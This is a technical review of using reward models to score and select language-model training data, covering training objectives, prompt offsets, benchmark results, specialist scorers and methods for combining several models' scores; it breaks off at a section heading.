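# Scoring training data with several reward models: combination, specialisation and the limits of the scores as quality labels

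## How a reward model's score becomes a label on training data

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which predicts how good people would find the response. Developers first used reward models to train chat assistants through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model writes responses, a reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards responses that scored well. A simpler use is to score a stock of responses before training starts and use the scores to choose which ones a language model will train on. Each score is then a quality label for a training example, and so is any decision based on it, such as keeping one response and dropping another.

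Labelling data with a reward model is appealing largely because it takes little compute. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of ways to train reward models, estimates that producing one score takes about as much compute as generating a single token (a word or a piece of a word). A developer can therefore label far more responses than annotators could read. The value of those labels depends on how the reward model arrives at its scores.

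### Two training objectives

A reward model usually begins as an ordinary language model. The developer adds a layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the response into a single number, then trains the network on human judgements. These are either ratings, where an annotator grades each response by itself, or preferences, where an annotator picks the better of two responses to the same prompt.

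Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators grade the helpfulness of each response in a pair on a five-point scale, then say which was better and by how much. The annotators often disagreed. Agreement on the raw preferences was 0.489, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.878 only after the researchers discarded outlying votes, pairs with widely spread votes and pairs whose votes averaged out to a tie. A reward model trained on this dataset therefore learns from preferences on pairs where people mostly agree.

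For preferences, the standard objective rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength $p$ and sets the probability that a judge picks item $i$ over item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on RLHF, derives the training loss from there in a few lines. Write each strength as $e^{r}$, so that the score $r$ can be any real number, and divide top and bottom by the first strength. The probability then depends on the difference between the scores and on nothing else:

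$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the response that the annotator chose, $y^-$ the one that the annotator rejected, and $\sigma$ the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

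$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

The loss is 0.05 when the chosen response scores 3 points higher than the rejected one, and 0.31 when it scores 1 point higher. If the rejected response scores higher, the loss is 1.31 for a 1-point lead and 3.05 for a 3-point lead. Most of the training signal therefore comes from pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order.

The alternative, regression, trains the reward model on human ratings. The loss is the squared error $(r(x,y)-h(x,y))^2$, where $h$ is the human rating, and it is computed separately for each response. The score is therefore on the same scale as the ratings. In the models that Wang and colleagues trained, an output near 4 means perfectly helpful and an output near 0 means not helpful. Bradley-Terry scores have no such fixed meanings. Their best model, which was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss in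 its last stage, gave the responses in one benchmark scores from −33.5 to 2.65, and a response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair.

Regression and Bradley-Terry training produce about equally accurate models, at least when the data match. RewardBench measures pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs to the same prompt that a reward model ranks in the same order as the reference labels. On this benchmark, Wang and colleagues got 93.0 percent with regression on helpfulness, 91.5 with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, and 92.7 with a variant that weights each pair by the strength of the annotators' preference. Training first by regression and then with the weighted Bradley-Terry loss reached 93.7. For labelling data, the larger difference between the objectives is what a score means when there is no second response to compare it with.

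### The prompt offset

Take a trained reward model and add a constant $c(x)$ to the score of every response to prompt $x$, with a different constant for each prompt if you like. The difference inside the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

$$[r(x,y^+)+c(x)]-[r(x,y^-)+c(x)] = r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)$$

and the constant is gone. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the rule for any set of items: one constant added to all the scores leaves every preference probability as it was. Since annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, the constant is free to vary from prompt to prompt. This constant is the prompt offset, and pairwise training leaves it unconstrained. Nothing in the loss makes a score of 2 on a request for a recipe mean the same as a score of 2 on a question about tax.

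*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and describes this ambiguity as well known. It also proves that equivalent reward functions lead to the same optimal language model under the usual RLHF objective, which helps explain why RLHF could work even though the offset for each prompt is arbitrary.

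Regression on human ratings does constrain the offset, the constant added to every score for a prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) splits the squared error over the responses to one prompt into two parts. The first measures how far the differences between scores are from the differences between ratings, and the second is the squared gap between the prompt's mean score and its mean rating. The offset affects only the second part, so training pulls the prompt's mean score towards its mean human rating.

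The network computes the free offset from the prompt and the responses, so the offset is not necessarily random and may carry information about quality. The measurements are in the section on selecting responses across prompts.

### Three uses of a score

The simplest use of scores is best-of-n, which means sampling n responses to one prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. When a developer then fine-tunes on the responses kept, the procedure is called rejection sampling. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of open chat models, describes it at scale. Meta sampled several outputs per prompt from its largest model, which had 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned both that model and the smaller ones on the highest-scoring outputs. Lambert says that 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt is usual. He also notes that nobody has yet published a fully open reproduction of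 the method, and finds this hard to explain. Best-of-n compares responses only within a prompt and keeps only the top one, so it does no harm if the reward model ranks the rest in the wrong order.

A developer can also turn scores into pairs for preference training. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) sampled five responses to each prompt from the model they were about to train and scored them with the reward model PairRM. They used the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest as rejected, and left the other three unused. Again, scores are compared only within a prompt, but now the lowest score matters as well as the highest. If the lowest-scoring response is actually good, the language model learns to avoid it.

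Pooled selection is different in kind. The developer puts the responses to many prompts into one list, ranks them by score and keeps a fixed share. Every response now competes with every other, whatever its prompt. Lambert has a small example with five prompts and four responses to each:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
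| Prompt 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Prompt 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Prompt 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Best-of-n keeps one response from each row. Taking the top five scores from the whole table instead keeps 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, which gives prompt 3 two places and prompt 5 none. Lambert worries that such a list favours easy prompts. The offset is another concern. Raising all four scores of prompt 5 by 1 gives that prompt four of the five places and removes prompts 1, 2 and 4 from the list, but it doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, the best response to each prompt or any chosen and rejected pair.

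A single cut-off score for a whole dataset has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend filtering fine-tuning data with regression models, whose scores support an absolute threshold, and using Bradley-Terry models only to rank responses to the same prompt. That advice follows from the form of the loss and the spread of one model's scores, so it does not establish how badly Bradley-Terry models filter data in practice.

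### From labels to a trained model

Selected responses usually go into supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model to reproduce them by raising the probability of each of their tokens. This training normally doesn't use the scores, so a response that barely passed selection counts as much as the highest-scoring one.

Preference optimisation trains a language model on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the language model, replacing the score with $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$. Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen reference copy, and $\beta$ is a constant. SimPO drops the reference copy, uses the average log-probability per token instead, and requires the chosen response to lead by a fixed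 margin. In both methods, the pairs normally record human preferences, but here a reward model supplies the labels instead. The labeller's quality affects the result. Meng and colleagues reported significantly better performance when they ranked the same kind of data with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM.

Most work on reward-model labels separately measures whether the trained model has become more helpful, using two automatic chat evaluations in which no person reads the answers. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 mostly straightforward instructions. In the set-up common in 2024, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the baseline answers and judged whether the new model's answers were better, which gave a win rate. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts from real users, more than half of them about code. An older GPT-4 provided the baseline answers, and GPT-4 Turbo was again the judge.

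Language-model judges tend to favour long answers, so AlpacaEval 2 reports a length-controlled win rate, which is statistically adjusted, alongside the raw one. The correction can reverse a result. Meng and colleagues compared Mistral models trained with DPO and with CPO, a rival method. CPO had the higher raw win rate, 28.8 percent to 24.9, but DPO had the higher length-controlled rate, 26.8 percent to 23.8. CPO also led by 22.6 percent to 16.3 on Arena-Hard, which they reported without a length correction.

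The best language model that Wang and colleagues trained with their reward model scored 85.0 on Arena-Hard, against 79.3 for GPT-4o. They cautioned that the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, which most people rate below GPT-4o, might be unable to assess answers at that level properly.

### Why use more than one reward model

Public reward models differ in their training data and purpose. The six main models in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments each have 7 to 8 billion parameters and began as Qwen, Llama or Mistral language models. Three were trained on pairwise preferences and three on ratings of attributes such as helpfulness. The comparison also includes WildReward-8B, which was trained on signs of user satisfaction in real conversations. Other reward models predict only whether the answer to a reasoning problem is correct.

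When reward models disagree about a response, a developer has no sure way to tell which one is right. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a study of bias in reward models, describes how a model trained on a large public preference dataset learns to exploit surface cues that predict the chosen response in that dataset. The model has fitted its data correctly, but the cues may have little to do with quality elsewhere.

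A reward model's scores also depend on who or what supplied its training preferences. Wang and colleagues compared their best reward model with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B on the hardest chat section of RewardBench. The two were within 2.2 points of each other where people had supplied the reference labels, but the Skywork model led by 10.8 to 19.2 points where GPT-4 had supplied them. The likely explanation, which the researchers offer as a possibility, is that the Skywork model's training data included judgements by GPT-4. If so, when a developer labels data with that model and evaluates the result with a GPT-4 judge, the evaluation is not fully independent of the labels.

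An ensemble is a set of reward models whose scores on the same response the developer combines, by averaging or by some more cautious rule. Where the members come from matters a great deal. The easiest way to get several is to train copies with the same base model and data but different random seeds. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained one configuration of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the versions ordered 15 to 19 percent of response pairs differently. Switching from regression-type losses to Bradley-Terry on the same preference data raised the figure only to between 20 and 22 percent. But if a surface cue predicts the chosen response in the data, every copy can learn it, so agreement among copies is weak evidence that the cue is a good one.

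Reward models with different origins are more likely to make different mistakes, but models from separate developers can still share a base model or training data. Of the six core models in *Poolwise*, four started from Llama 3 or 3.1. According to their documentation, two of the six were trained on the HelpSteer2 ratings and another two on its predecessor, HelpSteer.

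## Benchmark evidence: what different reward models are good at, and what accuracy predicts

Combining reward models is only worthwhile if some are right where others are wrong. Benchmarks that report accuracy separately for each kind of prompt give the most direct evidence of this. The most widely used of these, RewardBench, and its successor both come from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit.

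### How the two benchmarks are built

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, built RewardBench from prompts that each have a chosen and a rejected response. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which a reward model scores the chosen response higher, so random scores would get 50 percent. Many of the 358 Chat pairs are easy because they compare an answer from GPT-4 Turbo with one from a much weaker model. In many of the 456 Chat Hard pairs, the rejected response reads well but answers a slightly different prompt. The 740 Safety pairs test whether a reward model prefers refusals of dangerous requests and answers to harmless requests that merely contain an alarming word. The 1,431 Reasoning pairs compare correct code with buggy code in six programming languages, and reference solutions to mathematics problems with a language model's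 incorrect ones. A fifth section collects the test sets of older preference datasets and has half the weight of the others, partly because its labels are noisy.

ArmoRM, which has 8 billion parameters, came first in the 2024 results with 89.0 percent. FsfairX, in third place, scored higher than ArmoRM on Chat (99.4 percent to 96.9) but much lower on Chat Hard (65.1 to 76.8).

RewardBench no longer separates the best models well. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a top score of 94 percent. Many of RewardBench's prompts also came from existing evaluations of language models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a new set of 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of which are previously unreleased requests that people had typed to chatbots. In five of the six domains, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones.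 A reward model earns a point only if it scores the correct response highest, so random scores would earn 25 percent.

| Domain | Prompts | What sets the correct response apart |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It has no factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It meets a checkable constraint, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the right answer |
| Safety | 450 | It refuses or complies as a written rubric requires |
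| Focus | 495 | It answers the prompt itself, not an altered version of it |
| Ties | 102 | Several responses are correct, and all should outscore the wrong ones |

The labelling method differs by category. For Factuality, GPT-4o sorted responses into accurate and inaccurate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate response in each set of four, and the researchers dropped the roughly 30 percent of items where the two results conflicted. For precise instruction following, a program checks whether each response meets the constraint, and all four responses come from the same language model so that their general quality is similar. People checked every Math and Safety item.

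The Ties domain has its own scoring because its prompts have several correct answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven, and a good reward model should score them about equally. Sixty percent of the Ties score depends on whether every correct answer outscores every wrong one. The other 40 percent depends on whether the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one exceeds the spread among the correct answers. The overall score is a plain average of the six domain scores, and Ties has fewer prompts than Focus, so each Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as a Focus prompt.

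Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. Part of the drop is probably due to the new format, in which the correct response must outscore three wrong ones. A reward model that ranks the correct response above any given wrong one 90 percent of the time would rank it above all three only 73 percent of the time, if the three comparisons were independent.

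### Scores by domain

Malik and colleagues published these results for seven open models. LMUnit is a language model used as a judge, and the other six are ordinary reward models.

| Model | Math | Factuality | Safety | Precise instructions | Ties | Focus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 77.6 | 84.6 | 96.7 | 66.3 | 81.2 | 98.4 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | 72.7 | 87.2 | 91.3 | 54.4 | 90.1 | 96.8 | 82.1 |
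| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 77.0 | 79.9 | 94.0 | 50.0 | 72.9 | 96.4 | 78.4 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 70.0 | 78.5 | 95.8 | 37.2 | 83.2 | 95.4 | 76.7 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 69.9 | 74.1 | 96.4 | 41.9 | 86.2 | 90.3 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 69.9 | 81.3 | 88.4 | 41.9 | 88.3 | 86.5 | 76.1 |
| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 68.8 | 91.8 | 45.0 | 76.5 | 97.6 | 73.9 |

The models' ranking changes a lot from column to column. URM-Llama-3.1-8B has the lowest average of the seven but the second-highest Focus score. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2, which Malik and colleagues trained themselves, is second on Ties and third on Factuality but last on Safety and Focus. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a proprietary language model they tested as a judge, scored 89.8 on Math, 12 points above the best of the seven, but its Focus score of 80.5 was below all of theirs.

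Even so, one 8-billion-parameter model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, leads four of the six columns. A developer who already uses it would gain accuracy from another model in this table only on Factuality and Ties. In June 2026, Viswanathan and colleagues still gave 84 percent, this model's score, as the best on RewardBench 2.

Small accuracy differences in domains with few prompts are weak evidence that one reward model is better than another. With 183 Math prompts, an accuracy near 70 percent has a standard error of about 3.4 points. With 160 prompts for precise instruction following, the standard error is about 4 points.

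### Where specialisation comes from

Finished reward models differ in so many ways that a leaderboard cannot isolate the cause. Malik and colleagues also trained 120 reward models of their own, varying the data, the base model and the training settings. One dataset, from the Tulu project, has 270,000 pairs with preferences from GPT-4o. The other, from Skywork, has 80,000 pairs selected from existing preference datasets. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the Tulu data gave 75.4 percent on Factuality and 76.2 on Focus, while the Skywork data gave 62.5 and 92.3. Training on both gave 74.3 and 90.7. A single model thus kept most of both strengths, which suggests that a developer who can retrain may get some of the benefit of an ensemble by merging the data. (Each figure is for the best of several runs, which flatters all of them somewhat.)

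The base model matters too, especially for mathematics. Trained on the Skywork data, a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6 on Math, compared with 66.7 for its Llama 8B counterpart. Even a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on both datasets reached only 69.9. Qwen models are already good at mathematics, and the ability seems to carry over into the reward model. Weaknesses carry over as well. Reward models built on Tulu's DPO checkpoint scored 86.0 on Safety, compared with 89.8 for those built on the earlier supervised checkpoint.

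Some reward models have a separate output, or head, for each attribute of a response. Such models can be trained on the HelpSteer datasets, which contain separate ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. ArmoRM predicts several such attributes and weights them according to the prompt. RewardBench tests only the combined score, so ArmoRM's first place in 2024 does not show how accurate any single head is.

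### Specialists for tool calls and legal answers

A tool call is a structured request in which a language model names a function and fills in its parameters. Public reward models have learned mainly from prose. *ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of them, ranging in size from 3 to 70 billion parameters, on FC-RewardBench, a set of 1,500 pairs of correct and incorrect calls. The models' results were inconsistent and generally weak. The mistakes in the incorrect calls are often small. In 650 of these calls, a parameter has the wrong value, such as five players where the user asked for six.

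To train a specialist, the researchers gave requests from public tool-use datasets to 11 open language models and compared each call with the reference answer. Calls that differed became the rejected responses. The language models had probably seen these datasets before, so the researchers replaced function and parameter names with random strings to stop them from reciting the right call. They then trained Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on 180,000 examples, using the Bradley-Terry loss plus a small penalty proportional to

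$$\big(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-)\big)^2$$

Under Bradley-Terry training alone, adding the same constant to both scores for a prompt doesn't change the loss, so the prompt offset is unconstrained. With this penalty, adding a constant does change the loss, and training pulls the two scores towards opposite sides of zero. This makes scores for different prompts somewhat more comparable, but the penalty pulls the offset towards zero regardless of how good the responses are.

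The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions beat all the general reward models on FC-RewardBench, and six much larger language models used as judges. The comparison favours them, because the researchers made the training and test pairs in nearly the same way. Best-of-n results are better evidence. When the largest version chose among 32 candidate calls from Qwen3-0.6B, average accuracy on five other benchmarks rose from 39.5 to 64.4 percent. Stronger language models gained less, and some became less accurate. Llama-xLAM-2-8b, already specialised for tool calling, fell from 67.0 to 61.6 percent on tasks with several turns.

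Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, went further and trained a separate reward model for each of three dimensions of Chinese legal answers. Style covers legal wording and sentence structure. Element covers whether the answer has the right parties, facts, statutes and decision, and Chain covers the reasoning that connects them. The researchers wrote scoring rubrics for each dimension, some for a program to apply and some for a language model, and scored responses from five language models. From the scores they built preference pairs to train Qwen3-8B. They compared the resulting specialists, called LexRM, with two general models from the table above:

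| Dimension and measure | LexRM specialist | Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Random choice or average candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style, pairwise accuracy | 81.75 | 78.50 | 52.50 | 50.00 |
| Element, quality of the selected response | 66.32 | 68.04 | 57.64 | 49.63 |
| Chain, quality of the selected response | 50.46 | 50.19 | 49.83 | 45.41 |

The top model on RewardBench 2 scored close to chance on Style. The Qwen-based model from the same series scored almost 6 points lower on RewardBench 2 but did better on all three dimensions, perhaps because Qwen models are stronger in Chinese. The specialists had only a slight advantage over this Qwen-based model, leading by 3.25 points on Style and 0.27 on Chain but trailing by 1.7 on Element. Choosing the right general model made far more difference here than training a specialist.

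Cai and colleagues showed that the specialists can be used for reinforcement learning. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B improved from 60.6 to 66.7 on the Element test when the Element model supplied the reward, but only to 60.9 when it was rewarded for correct final answers. They did not run the same training with a Skywork model, so it is unclear how much of the gain required a specialist.

### Weighting mixed data towards a target

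Collecting preferences for every new domain is expensive. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, instead keep one large mixed dataset and learn how much each example should count if the aim is to do well on a small, carefully labelled target set. Let $\ell(z_i;\theta)$ be the Bradley-Terry loss on pair $z_i$ for a reward model with parameters $\theta$, and let $w_i$ be the weight of that pair. Training minimises the weighted sum

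$$L^w(\theta)=\sum_i w_i\,\ell(z_i;\theta)$$

and the method looks for the weights that make the trained model's loss on the target set as low as possible.

All weights start equal. After a stretch of training, the method computes how the target loss would change if each pair had counted slightly more, and raises the weights of the pairs that would lower it. This requires differentiating through the training steps, which takes a lot of compute. Driss and colleagues therefore work on segments of the training run, and can learn the weights with a small model before using them to train a large one. For data that arrives later, they fit a simple rule that predicts a weight from a numerical representation of the example.

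One test used 155,577 human preferences from Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, as the mixed data, and 6,796 preferences in science, mathematics and coding as the target. The reward model had 0.5 billion parameters. Weighting reduced the loss on held-out target data to 0.578, 15 percent below training with equal weights, while the best method that kept or dropped whole examples reached 0.619. The 15 percent figure implies a loss of about 0.68 with equal weights, close to the 0.693 that a reward model would get by scoring both responses in every pair the same. By this measure, ordinary training on general preferences had taught the small model almost nothing about the target subjects.

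### Does accuracy predict results?

Lower loss and higher accuracy matter only if they improve results when a developer uses the scores. Malik and colleagues tested this first for best-of-n. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model that has had only supervised fine-tuning, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven evaluations covering mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction following and chat. For each of 113 reward models, the researchers kept the highest-scoring response to each prompt and calculated the language model's results from those responses. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with these results, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Factuality scores were the most predictive, and Math scores predicted results in both coding and mathematics.

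The set-up helped make the correlation high. The researchers chose a fairly weak language model because stronger ones got so many of the 16 responses right that the choice between them revealed little. The reward models also varied widely in quality. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar average correlation, 0.84, between FC-RewardBench and best-of-32 results for 11 reward models. But three of the 11 were their own specialist models, and the gap between those and the rest may explain part of the correlation.

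The second test used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. Malik and colleagues ran it with 17 reward models, again starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine evaluations before PPO. Their results fall into four groups:

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base and Tulu prompts, decent accuracy | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
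| Tulu base and Tulu prompts, poor accuracy | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu base, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Very inaccurate reward models gave poor results, but above a RewardBench 2 score of about 50, higher accuracy made no visible difference. The best language model in the first group, which scored 60.7, came from a reward model that scored only 55.5 on RewardBench 2. The three Llama-based reward models were the most accurate and the best at best-of-16, but PPO with them improved the language model by at most 2.3 points.

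Malik and colleagues conclude that for PPO a reward model should come from the same lineage as the language model being trained. Lineage here is narrower than model family, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct count as different lineages even though both descend from the same Llama base model. The gap between matched and mismatched reward models remained when the researchers loosened the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point, and three other reward-model benchmarks also failed to reveal it. The finding rests on one language model and three mismatched reward models, and the experiments do not isolate a cause.

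A higher RewardBench 2 score does not guarantee better best-of-n results either. The two reward models trained only on Skywork data scored 65.8 and 67.1 on the benchmark, but their best-of-16 results were lower than those of five Tulu-trained models that scored between 55 and 60.

Earlier work had already found that accuracy alone is not enough. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes cases where better reward models do not yield better language models. Malik and colleagues summarise a 2025 paper by Razin and colleagues, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, as showing that a reward model's success in RLHF depends on both its accuracy and how much its scores vary across the language model's responses to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, each response changes the language model by an amount that depends on how far its score lies from a baseline, such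 as the average for the prompt. A reward model that ordered every pair correctly but gave scores of 1.000 and 1.001 would therefore barely change the language model. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a small spread does not harm it.

### Different scores for equally good responses

More spread is not always better, according to Viswanathan and colleagues. They argue that differences in score help when they reflect differences in quality and do damage when the responses are equally good. Pairwise benchmarks mostly miss the damage, because every pair has a designated winner. The researchers therefore split accuracy into two quantities. Write $u$ for the true quality of a response, $r$ for its score and $\epsilon$ for a difference in score small enough to ignore:

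$$\text{discriminative ability} = P\big(r(a) > r(b)+\epsilon \mid u(a)>u(b)\big)$$

$$\text{specificity} = P\big(|r(a)-r(b)| \le \epsilon \mid u(a)=u(b)\big)$$

A reward model can rank responses of different quality perfectly and still have low specificity. Suppose that quality comes in whole steps, each step adds $s$ points to the score, and the score also contains an error spread evenly between $-s/2$ and $s/2$. The better response then always scores higher, but with a tolerance of $\epsilon$, measured in steps, specificity is only $\epsilon(2-\epsilon)$, or 0.19 for a tolerance of a tenth of a step.

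Real reward models behave much like this. Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah are both correct answers to a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, since Djokovic won the men's singles and Farah the men's doubles. The first version of Skywork's reward model scored Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3. It gave Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

On the Ties prompts of RewardBench 2, which are short factual questions, four open reward models had a discriminative ability between 93.3 and 99.2 percent and a specificity between 35.4 and 45.2 percent. ArmoRM was lowest on both. Averaging four scores from the same model, each computed with a few of the model's connections randomly switched off, did not help. The exact percentages depend on the tolerance the researchers chose and would differ for long answers.

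Viswanathan and colleagues argue that the unwanted differences often follow features that a language model can learn, rather than being random noise that training might average out. In one experiment they trained reward models on pairs of responses, 80 or 90 percent of which rewarded following an instruction correctly. In the remaining pairs, both responses were equally correct and the chosen one had more hedging words such as "possibly". Language models trained against these reward models got better at following instructions at first, then worse again with more training. In the 80 percent case, they also filled their answers with hedges.

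Their remedy is to give the same score to responses that the reward model cannot reliably tell apart. The method scores each response four times with random parts of the network switched off, uses the variation to estimate how likely two scores are to be equivalent, then groups the responses accordingly and gives each group a whole-number score. On the Ties prompts, this raised specificity for all four reward models but lowered discriminative ability. The drop was small for the two Skywork models but 14 points for GRM.

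They also trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the original and the grouped scores, and compared results in 24 settings. Grouping did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of them and never did worse by that margin. With three runs per setting, this criterion can miss a failure. For Skywork V2 on a mathematics test, grouping lowered the average from 51.6 to 33.4 because one run collapsed, but the collapse also made the standard deviation so large that the drop didn't count as a worse result.

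The experiments concern reinforcement learning, but the same weakness can affect labelled data. When a developer builds a preference pair from two equally good responses, the label depends on whatever feature made one score higher, and preference training then pushes the model towards that feature. Using best-of-n to pick one of several equally good responses doesn't lower quality, but over thousands of prompts it can fill a dataset with one style.

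### Choosing a scorer for data

Benchmark scores are a reasonable first filter when choosing a reward model to pick the best of several responses to a prompt. A model with a very low score is unlikely to be useful, and scores in the data's domain are more informative than the average. A lead of 2 or 3 points is not a good reason to prefer one model over another. Comparing a few candidates on a small labelled sample of the actual data is safer, as the Chinese legal results show.

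Reward models' rankings also depend on which language model wrote the responses. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models that shared a base model ranked responses from that model, or from its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. If a dataset mixes responses from Llama and Qwen models, a Llama-based scorer will therefore tend to keep somewhat more of the Llama responses than a Qwen-based one would. This tilt doesn't show up in a RewardBench 2 average, because the benchmark deliberately draws on many language models.

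For PPO, Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-ranking reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model itself. Their experiments did not test whether lineage matters in the same way for data that a reward model has filtered in advance. Both benchmarks also compare only responses to the same prompt. A reward model could get a perfect score even if it shifted all its scores for each prompt by an arbitrary amount, so its rank is no guide to how well it would select from responses pooled across prompts.

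## Ways of combining several scores

Averaging the raw scores of several reward models gives most of the influence to the model whose scores vary most, even if that model is not the most accurate, because different models' scores are rarely in the same units. If a developer adds a regression model's score on a five-point scale to a Bradley-Terry score that ranges over tens of points, the Bradley-Terry score determines the result of almost every comparison. When two models' scores are uncorrelated and one model's scores have three times the standard deviation of the other's, the more variable scores contribute 90 percent of the variance of the sum.

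### Putting scores on a common scale

The usual remedy is the z-score, which subtracts a model's mean score $\mu_i$ and divides by its standard deviation $s_i$:

$$z_i(x,y)=\frac{r_i(x,y)-\mu_i}{s_i}$$

To convert scores to z-scores, the developer has to choose which responses to compute the mean and standard deviation from. Using the whole dataset gives every model the same overall spread but keeps any offset a model adds to all responses to a prompt. Using only the responses to one prompt removes that offset, but it also removes real differences in quality between prompts and magnifies trivial differences within a prompt. If a model's scores for four equally good responses differ by 0.01, their z-scores will be about as far apart as those of four very different responses. With either choice, a poor reward model's scores end up with as much spread as a good one's.

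Combining ranks instead of scores discards even more information. In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) used ranks to combine nine public reward models for image inpainting, the task of filling in a masked part of a picture. They generated 16 candidates for each masked image, ranked them under each reward model and averaged each candidate's nine ranks. The candidates with the best and worst averages became the chosen and rejected images for DPO training. Differences in scale and outliers can't distort ranks, but a candidate that wins narrowly gets the same rank as one that wins by a wide margin.

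CaPO, an earlier method for image generators, keeps some of that information. It replaces a candidate's score with its average predicted chance of beating the other $N-1$ candidates:

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma\big(r(x,y_i)-r(x,y_j)\big)$$

This doesn't fully solve the scale problem, because a reward model with a narrow score range gives every candidate a value near 0.5 and so has little influence. Replacing the sigmoid with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss turns the formula into a rescaled rank. Yuan and colleagues trained two inpainting models with each version, and GPT-4 graded the results out of 100. The two models scored 88.50 and 83.66 with the CaPO version and 88.54 and 83.72 with the rank version, so the extra information the sigmoid keeps made no visible difference in this experiment.

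Calibration uses a held-out sample of responses with human ratings $h$. For each reward model, the developer fits a function that predicts the rating from the score, $f_i(r)=\mathbb{E}[h\mid r_i=r]$, and then averages the predictions. If the function is a straight line, its slope is $\rho_i s_h/s_i$, where $\rho_i$ is the correlation between the model's scores and the ratings, and $s_h$ and $s_i$ are the standard deviations of the ratings and the scores. A model whose scores barely correlate with the ratings gets a nearly flat line, so it has little effect on how the average ranks responses. Z-scores and ranks don't reduce a model's influence in this way. Calibrated scores also have an absolute meaning, because each is a predicted human rating. However, calibration discards any difference in score that didn't predict ratings in the sample, and the fit may not hold for data unlike the sample.

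### Fixed rules

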